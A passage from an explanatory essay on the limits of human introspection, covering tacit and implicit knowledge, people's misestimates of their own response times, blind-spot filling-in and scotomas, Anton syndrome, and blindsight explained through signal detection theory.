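# The Limits of Human Introspection into Perception, Language and Skilled Movement

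## What introspection is and how a report can be tested

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep it upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how they do it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve throws the rider's weight back to the left. For a bicycle leaning at angle θ and moving at speed v, the turn must have a radius r such that v²/r = g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a given angle, the sharpness of the turn, 1/r, must therefore be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists meet this condition, at least roughly, whenever they ride, but hardly any of them could state it.

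Similar gaps occur in seeing, speaking, catching, typing and choosing. Some people confidently describe a method that could not work. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how extensive the gaps are, and whether someone who is wrong about how they do something is also unreliable about what they feel, believe or want. The answer matters to anyone who relies on what people say about themselves, including designers who want AI systems to learn people's values from their words.

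Introspection means forming a judgement about one's own current or just-past mental states in a way not open to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: the judgement concerns a mind, the mind is one's own, and the state is going on now or ended a moment ago. A cyclist who thinks "I feel off balance" is introspecting, but one who thinks "the front wheel has turned left" is making a judgement about the bicycle. The time limit excludes much of what people ordinarily call introspection, such as explaining why they left a partner last month, which involves remembering and interpreting. Many philosophers also require introspection to be direct, to detect a state that already existed, and to take some effort, but they disagree about these requirements.

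A goal is the outcome a person is trying to bring about, such as cycling to the shop without falling off. A method is the steps or rule the person follows to reach the goal, described at a level that could be put into words, such as steering into the fall. A mechanism is the processing in the brain and body that carries out the method or produces the behaviour. For balance, this includes signals from the eyes, inner ear and muscles. Most cyclists know their goal and could learn the method from a book, but they cannot observe the mechanism by introspection. A physiologist may understand the mechanism in detail without knowing the cyclist's goal.

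An older distinction, which cuts across these terms, separates the contents of the mind (what a person sees, feels, thinks or wants) from the processes that produce them. A person asked for the capital of Peru thinks of "Lima" but is not aware of the search that found it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson based their well-known 1977 attack on self-explanation on this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they denied access only to processes, and thought people could know their own attitudes and sensations with near certainty. The distinction is useful but has exceptions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*, people can report some intermediate steps, such as silently rehearsing items in memory or shifting their attention during a visual search. No major philosopher holds that everything mental is open to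 introspection, and the standard examples of what is not are early visual processing and the detection of speech sounds.

Polanyi called what the cyclist has "tacit knowledge", and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Psychologists mostly speak of implicit knowledge, meaning information that controls a person's behaviour but that the person cannot report. In an experiment by Hayes and Broadbent (1988), for example, participants typed an attitude, from very unfriendly to loving, into a computer "person" and tried to make it respond in a friendly way. The twelve attitudes were numbered, and the computer's reply was the participant's number minus two, plus a random −1, 0 or 1. In one version the reply depended on what the participant had just typed, and in the other on what they had typed the turn before. People learned to control both versions. They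 could describe the immediate rule accurately, but they gave very poor accounts of the delayed one.

Hayes and Broadbent took this as a sign of two separate learning systems, and supported the idea by reporting that a distracting second task affected the two versions in opposite ways. However, *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes a replication by Green and Shanks that did not find these opposite effects. People can be unable to report what they have learned without having a separate unconscious learning system.

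### The rise and fall of trained introspection

The first experimental psychologists, in the late nineteenth century, used introspection as their main instrument and relied on trained observers. *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended* (Schwitzgebel, 2004) recounts that Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a leading early laboratory, reputedly refused data from observers who had made fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections, and that his student Edward Titchener wrote a training manual of about 1,600 pages. Some of the results lasted, including the description of colour experience by hue, saturation and lightness. But psychologists could not settle whether thoughts can occur without any sensory image, because each side had only its own introspections as evidence. From the 1910s behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study behaviour that anyone could observe, attacked the practice, and it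 had collapsed by the end of the 1920s. The cognitive psychologists of the 1950s resumed the study of mental processes but did not revive introspection as a method. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, introspection became a respectable topic again only in the early 2000s. Researchers now treat what people say about their minds as data to explain, and when a report conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they side with the model.

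### Checking a report against something else

A report here is whatever a person says, rates or selects when asked about their own mind or behaviour. Titchener could check some of these reports. When two notes sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, fainter note whose frequency is the difference between the frequencies of the other two. Its pitch can be calculated in advance, so he could ask students which of several test tones came closest to the note they thought they heard. A student who had only imagined the note would tend to choose the wrong tone.

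The simplest way to test a report is to compare it with a measurement, and reports sometimes do well. Dehaene (2011), in *Introspection et métacognition*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, describes work by Kroll and Kellicut in which people tried to remember three letters through a distraction and then said how many times they had silently repeated them. Their counts predicted recall better than the experimenters' objective measures of rehearsal did. But an accurate report does not always come from introspection. When students judge whether they have learned something, their judgements correlate with later recall at 0.38 if they judge at once and at 0.90 if they wait. The simplest explanation is that students who wait test themselves by trying to recall the item, and an outsider could give them the same test.

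Dehaene also distinguishes two ways a report can be accurate. A person's estimates can rise and fall with the true values and still be far too high throughout. Which kind of error matters depends on how the report will be used.

A missing report is harder to interpret. Shanks and St. John proposed two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that a person learned something without awareness. Their information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually drives the behaviour. Their sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

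They tried both on a widely cited experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987). Participants pressed one of four buttons to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over 4,608 of these final trials, people became faster. When the experimenters moved the target to the diagonally opposite quarter, people slowed again, so they had learned something about position and had not just warmed up. Yet no participant could state any of the rules, or even which four of the six earlier trials mattered.

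This is not a clean case of knowledge without awareness. The test of awareness fails the information criterion because the experimenters gave credit only for a complete sequence, although knowing trial 6 alone would have helped. After a target in one particular quarter, two of the four quarters were each twice as likely as the other two to come next. A participant could have noticed this, sped up because of it and said so, and still have been counted as unaware. The test also fails the sensitivity criterion. People showed their knowledge with the screen in front of them, their fingers on the keys and one response following quickly on another, but the experimenters then asked for a verbal report without those cues. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible, so that only the instructions differ.

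People may fail to report something for reasons other than lack of awareness. They may have known a fragment that the question did not cover, forgotten it by the time they were asked, or needed a cue that the question did not supply. Asking earlier can change what people notice. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues that Shanks and St. John cite, people seemed aware of 18% of the pairings between stimuli when questioned only afterwards, and of 77% when they had also given estimates during learning, because the earlier questions had drawn their attention to the pairings. Extra questions can also overload people. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* warns that, in studies of barely visible stimuli, giving people three tasks at once impairs every measurement. Because of problems like these, Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious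 learning in any of the areas they reviewed. They were applying a demanding standard to the evidence available in 1994, and their conclusion is compatible with the weaker claim that people often cannot report what guides them, which is all that the definition of implicit knowledge requires.

Confidence ratings can also test whether people know what they know. Under the zero-correlation criterion, which the psychologist Zoltan Dienes and others developed in the 1990s, a person has knowledge without knowing that they have it if they answer better than chance but their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. For example, someone might sort 100 strings of letters by whether they fit a hidden pattern, and get 65 right. If they are right on 65% of the answers they call certain and also on 65% of those they call guesses, they cannot tell their knowledge from their guesswork. However, a correlation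 of zero can easily arise by accident, from too few trials or careless use of the rating scale. Nor does a strong correlation show that people know why their answers are right. A native speaker may be rightly certain that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. Confidence can even be higher before wrong answers than before correct ones. Metcalfe (1986), in work that Dehaene describes, had people rate every ten seconds how close they felt to solving a puzzle, and they gave "warmer" ratings before wrong solutions.

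None of this shows where a correct report came from. To find out, researchers use an observer comparison, which tests whether people describe their own mental processes better than outsiders who have seen the same behaviour. Suppose shoppers say that they chose a product for its quality. An outsider who watched the choice might guess the same, based on ordinary beliefs about why people buy things. If the shoppers' explanations are no more accurate than the outsiders' guesses, and are wrong in the same places, the shoppers may be relying on those beliefs too. Equal accuracy does not prove this, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If the shoppers are more accurate, they may just have more evidence about their own behaviour. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people know their own attitudes better than strangers do mainly because they have watched more of their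 own behaviour, so a fair comparison has to give the observer the same history.

### Estimating one's own response time

*Limits on Introspection* (Corallo, Sackur, Dehaene and colleagues, 2008) compared people's estimates of their own response times with the measured times. Response time suits such a comparison because a computer can measure it to the millisecond and a person can estimate it straight after responding. Thirteen participants did a simple task, comparing two numbers, and after each trial marked on a scale how long they thought they had taken. Their estimates followed the real times closely. Changes that slowed their answers, such as making the numbers closer in size, also lengthened their estimates.

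Then the researchers added a task. Participants heard a tone and judged it, and a number appeared at some interval after the tone, so that on some trials they were still busy with the tone when the number arrived. Psychologists have long known that people answer the later stimulus more slowly when the interval is short. The usual explanation, which Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, lay out, divides each task into perceiving (P), deciding (D) and moving (M). Perceiving and moving can overlap with anything, but people can make only one decision at a time. If the number appears d milliseconds after the tone, the time to answer it is

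max(P<sub>tone</sub> + D<sub>tone</sub> − d, P<sub>number</sub>) + D<sub>number</sub> + M<sub>number</sub>.

Suppose that perceiving takes 100 ms, deciding 200 ms and moving 100 ms, figures chosen only for illustration. When the interval between the tone and the number is long, a person answers the number in 400 ms. When the interval is 50 ms, the answer takes 550 ms, because the decision about the number can't start until the decision about the tone finishes, 150 ms after the number has been perceived.

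Participants' estimates left out the wait entirely. They took much longer to answer the number at short intervals, but the times they reported barely changed. They could judge their own speed in the single task, so a general inability to estimate time does not explain the error. Marti, Sackur, Sigman and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, repeated the finding after training people, with feedback, to estimate the durations of sounds until their estimates correlated with the true durations at about 0.90.

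Researchers disagree about why people's estimates leave out the wait. Corallo and colleagues suggested that the estimates cover only the period when the brain's central decision-making capacity is available for the task. On that view, people do not become fully aware of the number until they have dealt with the tone, so they start timing late. Bryce and Bratzke prefer the explanation that people judge how hard the task felt and convert that into a time. Waiting does not make the number comparison harder, so the estimate stays the same. The original data give some support to each explanation. If people started timing late, their estimates should have been slightly shorter at short intervals, because they would exclude the time spent perceiving the number, but neither of the early experiments found that. However, when Corallo and colleagues made the later stimulus harder to perceive, estimates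 lengthened only at long intervals. Late timing predicts this result, whereas if people were judging difficulty, their estimates should have lengthened at every interval.

Later work makes the gap look narrower. Bratzke and Janczyk (2020), in *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance*, found that people's estimates did reflect the interference that arises when two tasks call for conflicting responses, even though the same people missed the wait. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, asked sixteen people how long the whole trial took, as well as its parts. Closely spaced stimuli delayed the answer to the later one by 255 ms, and estimates for that answer again failed to reflect the delay. Those estimates had an average correlation of 0.24 with the real times, compared with 0.70 for estimates of the total time from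 the tone to the last response.

The order of the senses seems to matter too. Nearly all the experiments that found the gap played a sound before showing a picture. When Bryce and Bratzke reversed the order and had people lay out the events of each trial on a timeline, people noticed the delay. A fixed limit on awareness should apply whichever sense comes first, and Bratzke and Bryce now suspect that the gap arises at least partly from how people remember the trial. If they are right, some of the participants who reported no delay may have briefly noticed it and forgotten it before anyone asked.

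## Gaps in vision that people do not notice

Each human eye has a patch that cannot detect light, and most people never notice it. Photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, line the retina at the back of the eye. Nerve fibres carry signals from these cells across the front of the retina to a single place, where the fibres leave the eye as the optic nerve. The fibres leave no room for photoreceptors there, so the eye cannot see anything whose image falls on that place. The matching region of the visual field is called the blind spot.

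Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, describe the blind spot as an ellipse about 5° wide and 7° high, centred about 15° to the outer side of the point the eye is looking at. Ten full moons would fit side by side across its width. On a page 30 cm away, its centre is 30 × tan 15°, or about 8 cm, from the point of fixation. Its edges, at 12.5° and 17.5°, are 6.7 cm and 9.5 cm from that point, so the gap is about 3 cm wide, and it is nearly 4 cm high.

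Readers can find the blind spot in their right eye by drawing a cross on paper and a dot, 1 cm across, 8 cm to its right. The dot should disappear when they close the left eye and look steadily at the cross with the right eye from 30 cm away. The blind spot's position varies a little from person to person, so it may help to move the paper slightly nearer or farther. Looking straight at the dot brings it back.

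The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the blind spot in the 1660s. He knew from dissections that the optic nerve joins the eye off-centre, and wanted to know what happened to light that fell there. He fixed two small pieces of paper to a wall, one to the right of the other and slightly lower, closed his left eye, looked at the left-hand paper and backed away until the other one vanished. *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision* (Ramachandran and Gregory, 1991) repeats a story that King Charles II used his own blind spot to make his courtiers' heads disappear.

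Nobody can find their blind spots with both eyes open. The optic nerve leaves each eye on the side nearer the nose, so the left eye's blind spot is to the left of fixation and the right eye's is to the right. Each eye therefore sees what falls in the other's gap, but this does not explain why there is still no visible hole when one eye is closed. The physicist David Brewster, writing in 1832, expected a dark spot on every landscape but found that the spot "has always the same colour as the ground", and he attributed this to "the Divine Artificer".

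Besides the blind spot, people normally fail to notice the shadows that blood vessels at the front of the retina cast on the photoreceptors. *Is What You See What You Get?* (Crawford, 2004), a philosophy thesis on these gaps, describes a way to see them. A person who looks at a plain surface while jiggling a small torch at the corner of one eye will see a web of dark lines. The shadows are normally invisible because they always fall on the same photoreceptors, and the moving light shifts them onto others.

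### What people see in the gap

Filling-in means seeing a region as continuous with its surroundings even though no signal comes from it. A person looking at a blue wall with one eye sees blue everywhere, including in the blind spot. If a long bar crosses the blind spot, the bar looks unbroken. Maus and Whitney (2016) point out in *Motion-Dependent Filling-In of Spatiotemporal Information at the Blind Spot* that a bar ending inside the blind spot looks cut off at its edge, although a pattern of stripes drifting into the blind spot appears to extend some way inside. What people see in the blind spot therefore depends mainly on what reaches its edges. In their review, *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, Weil and Rees (2011) cite an experiment in which a coloured border only 0.05° wide was enough to make the whole blind spot look that colour.

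The wider pattern also affects what people see in the blind spot. Ramachandran and Gregory showed people a red ring whose inner edge just overlapped the edge of the blind spot, and it looked like a solid red disc. When they added several thin red rings around it, people saw rings inside the blind spot instead of plain red.

All these findings rely on people saying what they see. Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, measured filling-in without asking about it. They showed 59 people two vertical bars of moving stripes, one after the other, and asked which had more stripes. One bar was intact, and the other either passed through the blind spot or had a piece of the same size covered or removed at the same place in the other eye's view. Anyone who saw stripes continuing across the gap would overestimate the number of stripes.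 People overestimated more at the blind spot than at the artificial gaps, so the blind spot's distance from the centre of vision cannot fully explain why people fill it in so well.

Part of the mechanism is known. Signals from the retina reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, where neighbouring groups of neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. An oval patch of V1, about 50 mm², corresponds to one eye's blind spot and receives direct signals only from the other eye. When that other eye is closed, the patch gets no direct signals, while the neurons around it respond normally to whatever borders the blind spot.

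In monkeys, neurons in the patch of V1 that represents the blind spot can still respond. Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (2015), in *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1*, activated them with a long bar moving across the visual field. Weil and Rees describe recordings in which a bar spanning both sides of the blind spot produced more activity than a bar on one side only. The responses came 12 ms later than responses to the same stimulus in the other eye. The delay could mean that signals pass from V1 to the next visual area, V2, and back again. Brain scans of people show a gap in V1's map of the visual field but not in V2's.

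Human V1 may work differently, or scanners may be too coarse to detect what electrodes can. Urale, Puckett and colleagues (2022), in *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, scanned nine people while a chequered bar swept over the blind spot. The scans showed no response in the blind-spot patch of V1, yet nobody reported seeing the bar split in two. Urale and colleagues concluded that areas beyond V1 probably fill in the missing part of the bar.

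### Does the brain fill the gap or ignore it?

Researchers agree that people see no hole, but they disagree about whether the brain produces anything to represent the missing part. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992) that it need not. He distinguished what a representation is about from what it is made of. A computer can store a picture of a red square by recording "red" for every point inside it, or by recording the outline and the label "red" once. Both files represent a square that is red all over. Similarly, the brain could represent a wall as blue all over without a separate signal for every part of the wall.

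One of Dennett's examples is wallpaper covered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. The fovea, the central part of the retina that provides detailed vision, covers only about 2° of the visual field, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length. Outside it, vision is too blurred to tell a portrait of Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob. Yet people who walk into the room see at once that the wall is covered in Marilyns. They have looked directly at one or a few, and have received no sign that the rest are different. In Dennett's view, the brain then records something like "more of the same", and he thought it virtually certain that it does not produce hundreds of detailed portraits.

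He thought the blind spot was an even simpler case. The brain has never received signals from that part of the retina, so no process in it is set up to use them, and nothing happens when they are missing. On this view, people who say the brain fills in the gap mistake "the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence".

Crawford recounts that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher Patricia Churchland disagreed, arguing that the brain adds visual information for the missing region, rather than people merely concluding that the wall is blue there. Ramachandran and Gregory had already reported experiments on artificial scotomas, which are temporary blind areas in the visual field of people with normal sight. Four people stared at a spot 6° to one side of a small grey square surrounded by twinkling dots. After about five seconds, they stopped seeing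 the square and saw twinkling dots in its place. The dots often seemed to creep inwards from the edges over two or three seconds.

The researchers then replaced the whole display with plain grey. People saw a patch of twinkling dots where the square had been for 2.4 seconds on average, although there had never been any dots there. When the dots in the surround had twinkled more slowly, those in the patch did too. If the brain had merely been ignoring the square, nothing should have persisted. Ramachandran and Gregory considered another explanation, that staring at the surround had altered the response of the neurons around the square, which then induced a twinkle inside it. They thought this process would probably be much the same as the one that had originally filled in the square.

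In another version, the surround was pink with flickering black dots, and the square was grey with moving black dots. The pink spread into the square after 2.8 seconds on average, and the flickering dots after 4.1 seconds. Between those times, people saw the square's own moving dots on a pink background instead of a grey one. This suggests that the brain fills in colour and texture separately.

These results may not apply to the blind spot. The grey square falls on working photoreceptors and takes several seconds to fade, whereas people fill in the blind spot instantly. Filling-in also differed in patients with small areas of retinal damage, who, according to a late note by Ramachandran and Gregory, filled in plain colours and fine static textures but not twinkling dots. Crawford, who sides with Dennett, argues that the demonstrations at the blind spot fit the idea that the brain ignores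 it, and that people think otherwise only because they imagine vision as a picture with every part painted in.

Dennett accepted that the question was empirical. He said it would count against his view if colour spread gradually, or if any effect depended on the brain having represented the detail and not just the conclusion. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, reviewed the experiments with this in mind. In one of them, Paradiso and Nakayama flashed a bright disc for 16 ms, followed by a thin ring inside the disc's outline. If the ring came 50 to 100 ms later, people saw the disc with a dark centre. The farther the ring was from the edge of the disc, the later it had to appear to have its greatest effect. It looks as if a brightness signal starts at the edge and moves inwards, at 110 to 150 degrees per second, until the ring blocks it. If the brain only attached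 a label to the whole disc, this should not take longer for a larger disc.

The best behavioural evidence about filling-in at the blind spot comes from an experiment by Murakami (1995). After watching movement in one direction, people see stationary dots drift the opposite way, even when the dots are shown only to the other eye. Murakami had people watch movement that they saw in the blind spot only through filling-in, and then tested the matching area of the other eye. They saw the drift there too, so neurons that respond to movement had apparently adapted to movement that never reached the retina. However, Cumming and Friend (1980) had found no sign that filled-in parts of a tilted pattern contributed to a similar aftereffect for tilt. Pessoa and colleagues think this result is hard to interpret, because the brain might complete the pattern at a later stage than the one that produces the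 tilt aftereffect.

They concluded that Dennett was right that a seamless view does not require a seamless representation in the brain, but wrong about some of the facts, because in several cases the brain does produce one, or something like it. They also noticed that Dennett had not separated the proposal that the brain ignores the blind spot from the proposal that the brain labels it. Murakami's result is difficult to reconcile with the first proposal, since motion-sensitive neurons would have nothing to adapt to if the brain ignored the region. Weil and Rees, with thirteen more years of recordings to draw on, also judged that filling-in at the blind spot is probably an active process.

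Dennett's claim that introspection reveals what a representation is about, but not how the brain encodes it, still holds. Ramachandran, Churchland and Dennett could all examine their own blind spots whenever they liked, but this could not settle their argument.

### Trusting the filled-in part more

People might still sense that what they see in the blind spot is less reliable than what they see elsewhere. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 24 people wearing shutter glasses, which let the experimenters show each picture to only one eye. On every trial, people saw two striped discs, one on each side of the point they were looking at, and chose the one with unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small inset in the middle with stripes at right angles to the rest. When the inset fell in the blind spot,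 people filled it in and saw an unbroken disc.

When the inset was visible, people chose correctly on 98.8% of trials. When both discs fell in blind spots, people chose each about equally often, with a slight preference for the left. A hidden inset in one of the discs did not change this, which confirmed that people could not see it. On the main test trials, one disc was in a blind spot and the other was fully visible, and both looked unbroken. Only the disc in the blind spot could be hiding an inset, so the sensible choice was the other one. Ehinger and colleagues expected people either to make that choice or to have no preference. Instead, people preferred the disc in the blind spot by 15%, with a 95% credible interval from about 8% to 21%.

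They repeated the experiment with new participants to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Location or task | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Blind spot | 15.0% for the filled-in disc |
| 2 | 27 | Blind spot | 12.5% for the filled-in disc |
| 2 | 27 | Above the blind spot | 6.6% for the disc on the same side of the eye's view |
| 3 | 24 | Blind spot | 13.2% for the filled-in disc |
| 3 | 24 | Nearer to fixation | 2.9% for the disc on the same side of the eye's view |
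| 3 | 24 | Farther from fixation | 4.8% for the disc on the same side of the eye's view |
| 4 | 25 | Blind spot, choosing the disc *with* an inset | 7.7% for the fully visible disc |

People slightly favour the outer half of each eye's view, where the blind spot lies. This explains part of the effect, but the preference was consistently stronger at the blind spot itself. In the fourth experiment, people asked to find an inset chose the other disc, which rules out a simple habit of choosing whatever appears at the blind spot. People seem to have judged the filled-in disc the better example of unbroken stripes.

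Alternatively, people may have learned over many trials that they never saw an inset in the blind spot, and favoured the disc there for that reason. In a fifth experiment, Ehinger and colleagues stopped showing visible insets at the comparison location above the blind spot too, and people still favoured the disc in the blind spot.

The effect is modest, and in most trials the discs really were identical. But it goes in the wrong direction, so people were not using any knowledge that part of the disc was a guess. The brain may still register the difference, because an earlier study by the same group recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that some later responses differed between filled-in and real stimuli. If so, this did not improve people's choices.

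### Scotomas caused by disease

Disease can create much larger gaps. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, leaving gaps called scotomas. Doctors map these by perimetry, in which the patient looks at a fixed point and says when a light appears elsewhere. Health websites and textbooks usually illustrate the vision loss as a photograph with black patches or a view down a black tunnel.

Patients do not recognise these pictures. David Crabb and colleagues asked people with glaucoma which of six pictures best matched their own sight, and none chose either of the two with black areas. *Assessment of patient perception of glaucomatous visual field loss* (Fujitani, Su and colleagues, 2017) reports that 54% of Crabb's participants chose blurred parts and 16% missing parts, while 26% were unaware of any loss. The result was similar for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Peli and colleagues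 cite a study in which 76% of 29 people with the disease rejected the official illustration with its black patch.

Fujitani and colleagues asked glaucoma patients to describe what they were seeing during the test, without using a fixed set of pictures. They tested 88 eyes of 50 patients, one eye at a time, with an Amsler grid, a square of fine regular lines. Patients stared at the centre, outlined any area where the lines looked wrong and described it in their own words. They described the area as missing or white in 31% of eyes, blurry or grey in 24%, and a mixture of these in 21%. They noticed nothing in 19% of eyes, and described something black or dark in only 5%. The eyes in which patients noticed nothing had much milder damage on average, and the few with black areas had the worst. So patients are more likely to notice large losses, especially when a regular pattern makes the missing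 parts obvious and the other eye cannot compensate.

People rarely see a scotoma, or blind area, as a black patch, because seeing black differs from receiving no signal. A black object looks black when working parts of the retina receive less light from it than from its surroundings, and a scotoma provides no such comparison. Similarly, the space behind people's heads does not look black to them, although they see nothing there.

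Peli and colleagues illustrate this with strong spectacles. A thick lens magnifies the middle of the scene, so the enlarged image covers some of what lies around it. Perimetry reveals a ring-shaped blind area that the wearer does not notice. The wearer sees the magnified view meet the normal view, though a strip of the world is missing between them. Sometimes an object moves out of the missing strip and startles the wearer by suddenly appearing, which opticians call the "jack-in-the-box" effect.

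Peli and colleagues suggest that many scotomas work in a similar way. According to their carving hypothesis, the contents of the scotoma drop out of the scene, nothing replaces them, and the surroundings close up over the gap. To show what this might look like, they adapted a technique that photo-editing programs use to make pictures narrower. The program finds a path of pixels from top to bottom that crosses as little detail as possible, removes it and closes the picture up by one pixel. They forced the paths to run through the scotoma and repeated the process until everything in it was gone. The paths spread out above and below the scotoma, so the distortion is greatest near it and fades with distance. The gap is very hard to spot in the finished picture.

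Some patients report this kind of distortion. Two people with small scotomas to the right of fixation, caused by brain damage, said one shoulder of a person in front of them looked thinner than the other. In a rarer condition, damage where the optic nerves cross removes the outer half of each eye's view. If one eye also turns inwards, a vertical strip in the middle of the scene falls in neither eye's remaining view. These patients see the two sides joined together, and an examiner's face looks too narrow.

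If the brain fills in a gap, objects on either side should look as far apart as they really are, but if carving closes up the scene, they should look closer together. The blind spot seems to fit filling-in better. Weil and Rees report that it causes little or no distortion around it, although one older experiment found that a line drawn through it looked shorter. Peli and colleagues regard the blind spot as a special case because it has been there since birth. They present carving as a hypothesis about damage to the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye and to the brain areas beyond them, and they have not yet tested most of its predictions on patients.

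### Blind people who say they can see

In Anton syndrome, a person who has become blind through brain damage insists that they can see. The Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton described the condition in the 1890s. Patients' eyes still work, but strokes have usually destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. They walk into furniture, describe clothes the doctor is not wearing and guess wrongly how many fingers someone is holding up. When challenged, they may blame poor light or say that they need their glasses. Such sincere but false explanations of one's own behaviour are called confabulations.

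The syndrome is a form of anosognosia, unawareness of one's own neurological deficit. It differs from ordinary unawareness of a scotoma because patients claim to see things, even after repeated failures. It is rare and known mostly from single cases, so its cause remains uncertain. Some neurologists think that patients mistake mental images for sight. Dennett, following the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, suggested that in anosognosia the damage has also destroyed the parts of the brain that would have registered the loss. He added that everyone with normal sight has a very mild form of the same condition, because they do not notice their blind spot.

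Less extreme forms are common soon after a stroke. Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, note that in the first hours and days after damage to the visual cortex, patients are generally unaware of what they have lost, even when it is half of the visual field. They come to understand it later, because things go wrong in daily life. In other words, they learn about their own vision partly as an observer might, from their behaviour. (Some can also respond to objects in the blind area that they say they cannot see, which is called blindsight.)

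### Is some of the space missing too?

Two sets of preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their predictions and methods in advance, test whether a gap in vision also alters the space that people experience. Both are part of a project in which supporters of rival theories of consciousness designed the tests together. According to integrated information theory, the experience of space depends on how neurons in the grid-like visual areas affect one another, so a person should experience less space if those connections are missing or different. Two rival theories belong to the predictive processing family, in which perception depends on an internal model of the world that the brain keeps correcting against incoming signals. According to these theories, the model should compensate for the gap, leaving perceived distances roughly unchanged.

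*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on people with normal sight, 32 in Glasgow and 32 in Toronto. In separate tasks, participants judge the distance between two dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of a circle around it, and the curve of a moving dot's path beside it. Coloured glasses let the researchers show the same dots to the eye that has a blind spot there or to the eye that does not, so any difference must come from the blind spot rather than the dots' position. The dots stay more than 1° from the blind spot's edge to avoid triggering filling-in.

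Integrated information theory predicts that distances across the blind spot will look shorter. Active inference, one of the two predictive theories, predicts judgements that are right on average but more variable. Neurorepresentationalism, the other, allows for a small distortion at most. Earlier experiments found little or no distortion, which favours the predictive theories, but they were not designed to exclude filling-in.

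Haun and colleagues, including Peli, put the same question to patients in Wisconsin and Boston who have scotomas from damage to the visual cortex, aiming for 24 patients per research group. Each patient sees two arrangements of dots in turn, one spanning the scotoma and one in an undamaged part of the visual field, and says which covers the greater distance. The researchers vary the comparison arrangement from half to one and a half times the original size to find the point at which the two look equal. If a 10 cm gap across the scotoma looked the same as a 9 cm gap elsewhere, for example, the patient would have lost a tenth of the distance. Integrated information theory and carving both predict such a loss, while active inference predicts none. Both 2026 papers set out the methods and predictions but do not report results.

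Participants in these experiments only have to compare things they can see, which people do well without noticing or describing the gap. Perimetry works for the same reason, because it relies on patients to report whether they see a light. People cannot report that a signal is absent unless someone puts a known object where the gap is and asks about it. Two marks on a sheet of paper are enough to reveal the blind spot. For glaucoma, Fujitani and colleagues needed about three minutes per eye with a printed grid. In their earlier work, the grid had revealed central damage in 92% of badly affected eyes but only 40% of mildly affected ones. Many patients who see nothing wrong with the lines therefore still need perimetry to find the gaps in their vision.

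## Visual information that people use but do not report

People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can answer questions about what is there. The condition follows damage to the primary visual cortex (V1). According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost first demonstrated it. When asked to guess where a light had appeared in the blind area, their patients pointed to the right place, though they insisted they could see nothing there. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues coined the term "blindsight" after studying a patient, D.B., who had lost the left half of his visual field. He could tell an X from an O on that side, though he said he saw nothing.

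The most studied patient, G.Y., lost almost all of V1 on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. He recalled that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". Yet in some experiments he could judge the direction of movement on his blind side almost perfectly. Weiskrantz and most later researchers concluded that people can make deliberate visual judgements without any awareness of what they are judging. The philosopher Ian Phillips, however, argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that these patients do see something, but that it is so faint and unlike normal sight that they are reluctant to say so.

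### Willingness to say "yes"

Phillips's argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how ready they are to report it. Suppose a faint light appears on only some trials. Because the visual system is noisy, the evidence for a light varies from trial to trial, even when no light appears. On an arbitrary scale, let the evidence average 0 without a light and 2 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2.

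The response criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying "yes". Suppose Anna and Ben both have a sensitivity of 2, but Anna says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 1, and Ben only when it exceeds 3.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when there is a light | 84% | 16% |
| Says "yes" when there is no light | 16% | 0.1% |
| Correctly picks which of two intervals contained the light | 92% | 92% |

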